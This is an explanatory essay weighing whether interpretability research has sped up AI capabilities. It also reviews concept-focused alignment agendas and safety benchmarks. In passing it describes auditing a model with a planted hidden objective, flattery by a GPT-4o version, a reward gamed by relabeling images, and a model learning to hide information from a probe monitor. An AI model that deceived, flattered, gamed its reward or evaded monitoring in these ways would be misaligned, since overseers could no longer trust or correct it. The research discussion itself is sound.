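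In a separate test, auditing agents given these descriptions investigated the deliberately misaligned model from the 2025 exercise. They found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without access to the training data. This result is more favorable to using model internals than the one in *AuditBench*, but it concerns a single planted objective, whereas *AuditBench* covered 14 behaviors.

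### Single neurons after all

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many researchers had concluded that individual neurons were uninterpretable. For example, one famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that were right, researchers would have to separate those concepts before they could study a model's activity.

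In 2026 several groups challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. In October Nick Cammarata, who had helped to find one of the original examples of superposition, wrote that researchers had misread those examples. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

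Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they develop by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". That phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last stages would find no connection.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, followed it in November with more systematic measurements of another Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

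Anthropic published related findings the same month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. The two inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

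*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested individual neurons on safety tasks. It found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Because neurons are already part of the model, researchers can use them without first training an autoencoder or labeling examples.

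A model can be hard to read even when each of its neurons is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. To stay within that limit, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody can read 286,000 labels for each token, even if every label is clear, so people would need software to pick out the ones that matter.

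Cammarata's essay also describes a reverse capability externality, in which engineers trying to build better image classifiers unintentionally made them easier to understand. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the network in which researchers had first studied these problems, with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version.

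### Smaller gains, or harder to measure

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits interpretability with several improvements to models, including Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, H3 and Based, but cannot yet point to a comparable success in safety. He gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals revealed the problem in advance or helped fix it. Potts writes that he would have been convinced if interpretability had played a meaningful part.

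The Opus 4.6 diagnosis came later and partly meets that standard, because activations helped Anthropic find the cause of a real fault in a model it was about to release. But the fault, answering in the wrong language, was not very dangerous, and like the flattery, it was visible in the model's behavior.

Safety gains are harder to measure than capability gains. Anyone can compare a new architecture's perplexity with the old one's, but researchers have no list of a model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against, and the substitute measures can mislead. Smith and colleagues note that the usual interpretability score for autoencoders gives every feature equal weight. An autoencoder could therefore score well with thousands of clear but rarely active features, even if a few obscure ones accounted for most of the activity.

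Measurement can't be the whole explanation, though. When researchers did find tasks with a clear score, such as detecting harmful requests or exposing planted behaviors, simpler methods usually outperformed sparse autoencoders and similar tools, whose gains on these tasks have so far been small. Probes are the main exception, if they count as such tools.

The capability gains look smaller under the same scrutiny. Interpretability may account for only a small part of the improvement in H3 and in Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, two of Potts's examples. Safety researchers now routinely compare their tools with the best alternative, but few of the capability claims have been tested this way.

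Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from problems that these benchmarks don't cover. For example, a model that usually gives correct answers might be reporting what is true, or what it predicts a human will consider true, and examples that separate the two may be hard to collect. Someone who could read the model's internals might be able to tell which. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since researchers could work on collecting better data instead. No test has settled the question, partly because a test would need the examples that Marks expects to be missing.

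Researchers make their strongest case for using representations to diagnose model behavior, but they rarely compare this with diagnosis by other means. No second team looked for the cause of Opus 4.6's foreign-language answers without the activations, so there is no way to know whether the tool saved Anthropic an afternoon or several weeks.

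## How large researchers say the effect is, and accounts of algorithmic progress

Several researchers have estimated how much interpretability has helped capabilities overall. Most did so in the first half of 2023, when H3 and Hyena were new and safety researchers were arguing about whether to publish findings of this kind.

### The publishing dispute of 2023

That February Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's study of induction heads, said on the AI risk research podcast AXRP that speeding up capabilities was by far his strongest guess for how his work could do net harm. He gave the example of a new architecture that induction heads seemed to have inspired, which he called S4, though his description fits H3. He was very concerned about publishing anything that could directly improve the largest models, and more relaxed about studies of small models and particular circuits. His example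 fits that distinction badly, because Anthropic's researchers first worked out induction heads in very small models.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, compared interpretability to research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. Filan thought safety-minded people at OpenAI had done much of the early work and that others had mainly used it to train better models. Nanda agreed that scaling laws might have done more harm than good. But he thought they had been much more useful for building AI than interpretability was likely to be, because they gave companies confidence that making models larger would keep improving them. Scaling laws don't explain how a model works internally.

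In March, Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote that the company didn't consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. Olah declined to describe what Anthropic considered safe, saying a detailed discussion would be irresponsible.

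In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, guessed that interpretability research was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But Soares expected that a field good enough to make AI safe would come across serious capability improvements first, and would have to start working in private before then. Soares proposed a network of researchers from different organizations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability research.

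On April 21 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that no general rule would work. As far as they could tell, most capability advances had come from broad insights and trial and error, and very few had depended on interpreting a particular network. They suspected this was because interpretability was still too weak to be useful for anything, and they expected better tools to help both safety and capabilities. They recommended showing findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that a few publications would have most of the effect, so a run of harmless papers is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

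Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish afterwards. He also thought newcomers worried about this far too much. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models interpretable, including disentanglement, make them worse at their task. β-VAEs, for example, produce blurry pictures. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing helps the smaller field more.

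A reader of Soares's post reported an argument for expecting interpretability research to contribute more to capabilities in the future. According to the argument, engineers have mostly improved models by tinkering, which gets more expensive as models grow, so they may start looking for ideas in interpretability research.

The most skeptical statement came from a commenter on an AI safety forum, also in 2023, who claimed that transparency research had almost no side effects on capabilities. The commenter asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that such research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena in reply, but it is a weak example because it roughly matched a transformer of modest size and never set the standard for language models. Zeiler and Fergus's image classifier is a better example, though its lead was so small and brief that the commenter might not have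 called it substantial.

The commenter was describing the past, and Soares, Hobbhahn and Chan agreed that interpretability had contributed little so far. They disagreed with the commenter mainly about whether that record was reassuring.

### Potts's list and two meanings of interpretability

In August 2025 Christopher Potts argued that people who see no improvements from interpretability are being unfair to it, and he listed some. The table shows whether each of his examples counts under a narrower definition of interpretability, which includes only research that sets out to explain what a model computes.

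| Improvement | What led to it | Interpretability in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's classifier | Pictures of what AlexNet's filters respond to | Yes |
| H3 and Based | Induction heads, more directly for H3 | Yes |
| Better steering of language models | Causal abstraction, which tests whether parts of a network act like the variables of a simpler algorithm | Yes |
| Registers in vision transformers | A search for the cause of odd attention patterns | Arguable |
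| Fixes for attention sinks and outlier values | Attempts to make models cheaper to run | Mostly no |
| Better positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token stands | Studies of why the older encodings handled long texts badly | Mostly no |

Potts says that every major innovation derives from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis guided by intuition. He argues that anyone who says improving a model falls outside interpretability has defined the field too narrowly.

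The forum commenter could accept every fact in the table and still see almost no externalities, since the last two rows came from people who were trying to improve models. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as interpretability. Engineers nearly always look at what a model is doing before they change it. If all such looking counts as interpretability, as it does under Potts's definition, then the claim that interpretability improves models can hardly be false, and it gives little help in deciding whether a safety team should publish a study of attention heads.

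H3 counts as interpretability-inspired under either definition, but people can still disagree about how much it mattered and how soon someone would have built it anyway.

### Which innovations made language models more efficient

Studies of algorithmic progress provide a partial check on these opinions. Algorithmic progress is improvement that doesn't come from using more computing power, and researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

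In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which innovations produced that gain. They define the gain from replacing an old method with a new one as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) units of computation to match what the old one achieves with C. If f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth as much computation. The gain can depend on C, so the same change may produce a larger gain in a large training run than in a small one.

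One study first varied a small transformer's activation functions, positional encodings, normalization, optimizer and learning-rate schedule one at a time. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the improvements tested, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, together produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

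They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. If the trend continues up to the amounts of computation used in 2023, the transformer would need 352 times less.

A second change also mattered more in larger models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the rule put too little of the budget into data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting it, assuming that developers had followed each rule while it was current.

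| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| More data, relative to model size | 3.7× | 16% |
| All smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms, which add. For the transformer, ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86/8.12, or 72%.

The large figures are extrapolations from very small models. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between LSTM and transformer scaling by up to 25% in either direction, the two biggest algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the total. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might account for the rest.

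### Whether any of it came from studying representations

Gundlach and colleagues don't trace where the ideas came from, but the two largest gains seem to owe little to research on learned representations. Attention came from work on machine translation. The Chinchilla team compared the final errors of many training runs, which doesn't require examining activations.

Among the smaller changes, Potts credits study of the transformer's learned representations with helping to improve positional encodings, which gave a small gain in these experiments. Even if representation research had produced all of the smaller changes, it would account for only a 2.6-fold gain. Crediting it with the whole unexplained factor of 6.5 as well would be too generous, and would still bring its share of the 22,000-fold gain to only 28%.

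The Chinchilla study might also count as interpretability under Potts's broad definition, because it analyzed how networks learn. That would add 16% to the field's share in the table. It wouldn't count on Nanda's view, because scaling laws don't describe a model's internals.

The method leaves out the contributions that representation research can best claim. Its baseline is an LSTM of the kind available in 2012, when language models already used the learned word codes that go back to Hinton's family trees, so it doesn't count the gains from those codes. It measures only training computation, which excludes what StreamingLLM and hybrid models save when they generate text. It also takes next-token prediction as given, so it excludes whatever persuaded OpenAI to pursue that approach. The period it covers ends in 2023, before companies adopted hybrids, sink terms and attention gates.

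Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that an innovation's benefit can grow or disappear as models get larger, which bears on H3 and its successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favored large models, but suggests that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up at the time. On either account, results from a toy task or a model with 125 million parameters are a poor guide to how much a design will help frontier models.

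### Newer and higher estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to models from 2025. Individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

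They then related capability C to training computation F by C = k ln F + b, where k measures how much extra computation helps when the method stays the same, and b rises when methods improve. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This figure is rough, since the estimates from the three families ranged from 1 to 50.

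Ho and colleagues don't divide this rate among innovations, and they single out only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In their data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the benefit is equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training computation. Companies trained these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Neither study connects the advance to work on representations.

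Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts algorithmic progress from 2023 to 2025 at 16× to 60× per year. Its estimate includes gains from post-training and tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues for a much lower figure. Its author, who disclaims any expertise, thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs $73, nearly 600 times less. The author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and code tuned to the hardware for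 2.5. Research on representations could have contributed to the factor of 5, but by these estimates most of the saving came from the other three factors.

The same essay puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category and describes them as probably very important, but has no way to measure them. Potts's positional encodings belong in that category, as do some of the benefits of attention gates. Representation research may therefore have helped most with handling long texts, where these accounts can't yet measure progress.

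In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. McCandlish, also now at Anthropic, made a similar point on the same day, as reported in Taiwan by 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). If algorithms matter this much, even a small contribution from interpretability could matter a lot, but the total effect of algorithmic progress doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

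### Dividing the credit for one advance

Even a full list of innovations wouldn't show how much credit each contributor deserves. When an advance depends on two contributions, removing either one may eliminate the whole gain, so each seems responsible for all of it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids counting the gain twice by crediting each contribution with the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributions could arrive.

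Suppose a new architecture saves a company $1 million a month, and we count the savings over two years. The architecture depends on a finding about what older models can't do and on engineering that makes the new design fast. Together, the finding and the engineering are worth $24 million, but the finding alone is worth nothing.

If nobody would have thought of the design without F, E alone is also worth nothing. The first contribution to arrive then adds nothing and the second adds the full $24 million, so each gets the average, $12 million.

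Now suppose that engineers without F would have reached the same design three months later by trial and error. E alone is then worth $21 million. Writing v for the value of a set of contributions, in millions of dollars, the credit is

F: ½ × v(F) + ½ × [v(F and E) − v(E)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × (24 − 21) = 1.5
E: ½ × v(E) + ½ × [v(F and E) − v(F)] = ½ × 21 + ½ × (24 − 0) = 22.5

The finding's share falls from 50% to about 6%, although the architecture and its history are the same in both cases. In general, if the finding brought the design forward by d months, its credit is d/2 million dollars. A paper can truthfully cite a finding as its inspiration whether d is two years or two weeks.

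In several well-documented cases, the delay d looks small. Other groups were pursuing ideas similar to those in StreamingLLM and GPT-1 at about the same time, and a simple search could have found Zeiler and Fergus's settings within months, if anyone had thought them worth trying. Nobody has a good estimate for H3 or Mamba, though Chan attributes only a small share of Mamba to interpretability, which implies a short delay.

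Applying the rule requires a value for E alone, and no citation or performance test supplies one, so the rule can only make the disagreement more precise. Two people who agree on every fact about H3 may still assign interpretability very different shares, because one thinks others would have noticed the weakness in recall within months and the other thinks it would have taken years.

### Unpublished work inside companies

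All of this evidence comes from published work, and the companies that train the strongest models publish little about how they do it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a study of activations had led Anthropic to a better architecture or training method, the company would have the same reason to keep that private.

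The publishing rules from 2023 could bias the record further. If Anthropic follows the procedure Olah described, it withholds the interpretability findings that seem most likely to help other developers and publishes the ones that seem harmless. Outsiders who study the published findings will then see little spillover, even if the withheld ones improved Anthropic's own models. One participant in the 2023 discussion guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities. Others found this unlikely, and nobody offered direct evidence.

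If companies published their measurements of algorithmic progress, outsiders could see how fast methods improve, but not where the improvements came from. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that companies probably measure their progress by training a new model and working out how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match it. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations and the new model took 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is about threefold. Davidson wants companies to repeat the comparison at last year's scale and publish the results. To trace the source of each improvement, outsiders would also need records of what the engineers had read or noticed before they made the change.

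### Successes are easier to remember

The public cases have a different bias. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Grace of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace advised treating the survey's estimates as optimistic, partly because people notice problems where progress is fast, and partly because problems with good measures may really improve faster than others.

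Lists like Potts's have a similar weakness. Suppose forty teams each design a layer around some interpretability finding, and two of the layers work. Another forty teams follow a hunch, and two of their layers also work. The finding made no difference to the success rate, but two successful papers will credit it, and those are the papers people remember. The thirty-eight failures mostly go unpublished. Judging whether interpretability helps requires knowing how often designs based on it fail, and nobody has collected that information.

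People also tend to remember work that makes a good story. The sentiment neuron still comes up in interviews years later, while learning-rate schedules rarely do. Research that influenced models but didn't make a good story can be forgotten in the same way. A less biased study would start with a current model instead of the findings, choose some of its design features at random, including dull ones, and trace each back to its origin. Outsiders can attempt this for open models such as gpt-oss and Kimi K3, whose designs are partly documented, but not for the strongest closed models.

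## Judging alignment agendas that focus on concepts

Several plans for making AI safe depend on finding, shaping or matching the concepts inside models. This is research on learned representations, so the historical cases offer some guidance on how much it might also speed up capabilities. Funders and researchers can use that guidance when they have to guess a project's side effects before they know its results.

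### Concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has spent several years on the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) explains this with the example of a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time nobody can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, number of molecules and volume. Because this is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, any mind that has to predict the gas has reason to use those three quantities.

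*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts include a translation of its own. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a concept Λ, the simplest version of the conditions is

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0 and H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here I is the information that two things share and H is uncertainty. The equation with I means that once Λ is known, X₁ provides no more information about X₂. The equation with H means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

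For example, suppose someone flips a bent coin 10,000 times, and one observer sees the first half of the results while another sees the second. If we know the coin's bias, meaning how often it tends to land heads, we can learn nothing more about the second half from the first. Each observer can also estimate the bias from their own half, usually to within 1.5 percentage points. Both could therefore form the concept of the coin's bias without talking to each other. As in most real cases, the conditions hold only approximately.

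Wentworth wants to understand such concepts well enough to build interpretability tools that keep working in new situations. He would then look through an AI's concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's planning toward it. If this worked, developers could choose a goal from the concepts a model already has instead of writing a watertight definition. A commenter on the 2025 plan doubted the last step, because concepts such as love and humor may depend on how human minds are built.

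The evidence that neural networks converge on the same concepts is mixed. According to *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review of the agenda, image networks often learn similar features and circuits. But BERT models from separate training runs generalized differently, and networks trained on the same mathematical tasks learned different representations even when the data came in the same order.

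Wentworth's 2025 plan doesn't discuss capability externalities. The theory has not yet produced a training method or an architecture, so it has no effect on performance to measure. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's directory of safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten people work on the theory full time.

### Concepts that have to change

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining the company Aligned AI, is concerned with what happens to a concept when an AI's picture of the world changes. *Concept extrapolation key posts* defines the skill he wants AI to have as safely extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a more general one.

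In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), Armstrong compared this to the history of physics. Energy meant something slightly different after relativity, but the old concept had a clear successor. Temperature has at least two successors: the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold.

An experiment by Armstrong's group used pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When an AI is rewarded for the "happy" pictures, the reward could depend on either the face or the word. If the AI later learns to change the word, it can earn the reward by labeling pictures of miserable people "happy". The group published a benchmark in which a system must detect when two features no longer appear together and propose each as a possible meaning of the original reward. People can then choose between them.

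The number of candidates could be huge. Armstrong described a task in which each picture shows the same digit twice, one copy above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a network could also classify the picture by any single curve. New, unlabeled pictures narrow the choice. If many show a 0 above a 1, for example, the two digits are the features worth separating.

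If the method worked extremely well, people could define human happiness by giving examples and let the system extend the concept. Armstrong doesn't expect it to work that well, and thinks researchers will learn more from experiments than from theory about how well it can work.

This agenda fairly obviously also advances capabilities, because a system that extends concepts correctly generalizes better. For example, a program that reads medical scans might learn to rely on a mark that one hospital prints on its images. Any company selling the program would want it to notice this mistake. Armstrong puts everyday changes, such as a car painted a new color, on the same continuum as changes in fundamental physics. Companies are likely to pay for progress on the everyday changes, but the extreme ones matter more for safety.

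In an online discussion, Armstrong named a different risk, that rapid growth in capabilities might bring superintelligence before his group's work is ready. He also expected his own research and other alignment research, including interpretability, to benefit from each other's progress.

### Models designed around human concepts

Other researchers try to build models that use concepts people can recognize. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists concept bottleneck models and Backpack language models among designs meant to be interpretable from the start.

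A concept bottleneck model turns an input into scores for a list of named concepts and computes its answer from those scores alone. To identify a bird, it might first estimate the wing color and the shape of the bill. If it gets the wing color wrong, an expert can correct that score, and the model recomputes its answer. Koh and colleagues, who introduced these models in 2020, found them about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. But someone has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, which is hard for a general-purpose model.

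A Backpack language model gives each word several fixed lists of numbers, which roughly correspond to different senses of the word. To predict the next token, it adds up the senses of the words so far, with weights that depend on the context. Because each sense always pushes predictions in the same direction, people can edit a sense and roughly predict the effect. Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2023 that a Backpack model with 170 million parameters matched a version of GPT-2 with 124 million. The more readable design therefore needed about 37% more parameters to perform as well, which made it less capable for its size.

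Sharkey and colleagues count capability gains among the possible benefits of interpretability, including faster text generation, better selection of training data and more efficient fine-tuning. They cite the H3 paper as an example of building components that people understand better. A safety review can therefore treat as an externality the same result that a research proposal presents as a success.

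Related work compares a model's concepts with people's. Researchers might show people pictures of a tomato, a strawberry and a fire engine and ask which is the odd one out. They then check which two pictures a model represents most similarly, and may train it to match people's choices. If this worked for abstract concepts, a model's idea of harm might cover the same cases as ours.

The results so far suggest that matching models more closely to people can improve performance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models in 2023 and found that the models most and least like people learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained vision models toward human judgments of similarity, and the models then generalized better on a range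 of tasks. Both teams present the better performance as a benefit of matching.

### Training on concept-level signals

Companies and academic groups have also begun to use a model's concepts during training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire used probes to estimate whether a model was making up a claim, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correcting such claims. With the probes running alongside it, Google's Gemma 3 12B became 58% less likely to hallucinate, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

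A model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to encode the information in a form the probe can't detect, without changing its behavior. Developers would then lose the probe as a monitoring tool as well as a training signal.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues avoided rewarding the model for a probe's reading. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), they looked for directions that represent unwanted concepts and removed them from the activations while fine-tuning the model:

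h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1. Removing the part of h along v means training can't build on the unwanted concept. In tests on models that learn to write insecure code and then also give malicious answers to unrelated questions, the method cut such answers about tenfold, and the models still did as well on the task they were trained for.

The clearest capability gain came from Meta. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an existing model. They trained a new model to predict those concepts as well as the next token, and fed the predicted concepts back into its activations. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one with 21.5% fewer tokens. A tool that safety researchers had developed to read models thus shaped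 the design of a method for training them. The reduction would matter much more if it persisted in far larger models, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Measuring safety gains against the usual trend

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They don't count a smarter model as a safer one, because intelligence can make a system more dangerous as well as more careful. They ask researchers to measure how much a method advances a safety goal and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at classifying images.

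Suppose that among ordinary image classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with one extra point on a test of detecting unfamiliar images. Three hypothetical models illustrate the rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Safety score | Score expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 70 |

Model C has the highest safety score, but only because it is more accurate. Its score is no higher than the usual trend for its accuracy. Model B scores six points above the trend, so its designers improved safety beyond what ordinary progress would have achieved.

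Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve a classifier's ability to detect unfamiliar pictures separately from its accuracy, although the two usually rise together. They advise the most cautious researchers to choose methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

They also answer the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some safety problems. They argue that plenty of important problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the many people already working on capabilities to make those advances.

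By this rule, removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning resembles model B, since it reduced malicious answers without improving the model's performance. Training vision models on human judgments is closer to model C. Goodfire's work on hallucination is harder to place, because a model that stops inventing facts may be more honest but is also a better product. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and honesty, and that better accuracy is a capability gain.

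The rule has a more serious gap for research on representations. It measures a method's effect on the model it is applied to, but some past spillovers came from what other people did with a finding. Anthropic's researchers didn't make any model more capable when they described induction heads, so their study would have shown no capability externality under this rule. Yet Fu's team used it to design H3 within a year.

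### Correlating safety scores with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests safety benchmarks rather than methods. It warns that if more capable models automatically score higher on a benchmark, companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They first put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table B, adjusted so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. They then find the weighting of the benchmarks, called the first principal component or PC₁, that spreads the models out most. Model i's capability score is

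(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. Finally, they compare the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The capability scores below are real, but the safety scores are invented.

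| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 71 | 55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.58 | 74 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 58 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 52 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.86 | 40 | 81 |

On the quiz, only the top two models swap places. Each has a rank difference of 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, which means the quiz mostly measures capability. For jailbreaks, the squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which gives ρ = 1 − 168/120 = −0.40. More capable models tend to do worse, so making a model more capable isn't a reliable way to improve its score.

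The real results varied just as widely:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, a skill used to study how people might supervise stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
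| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

The choice of score can matter as much as the subject being measured. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy perfectly, but the Brier score, a common measure of this match, also includes a term for the remaining uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, this term is p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. It is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure without this term had a 20.1% correlation.

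Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger. They don't test interpretability, because it has no well-established benchmarks. As a result, none of the concept-focused agendas has a measured correlation with capabilities.

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the paper, objected that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have usually put more safety work into them, so safety and capability would rise together even if neither caused the other. If companies started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for biological weapons could turn positive without any change in the benchmark. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing which models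 to include.

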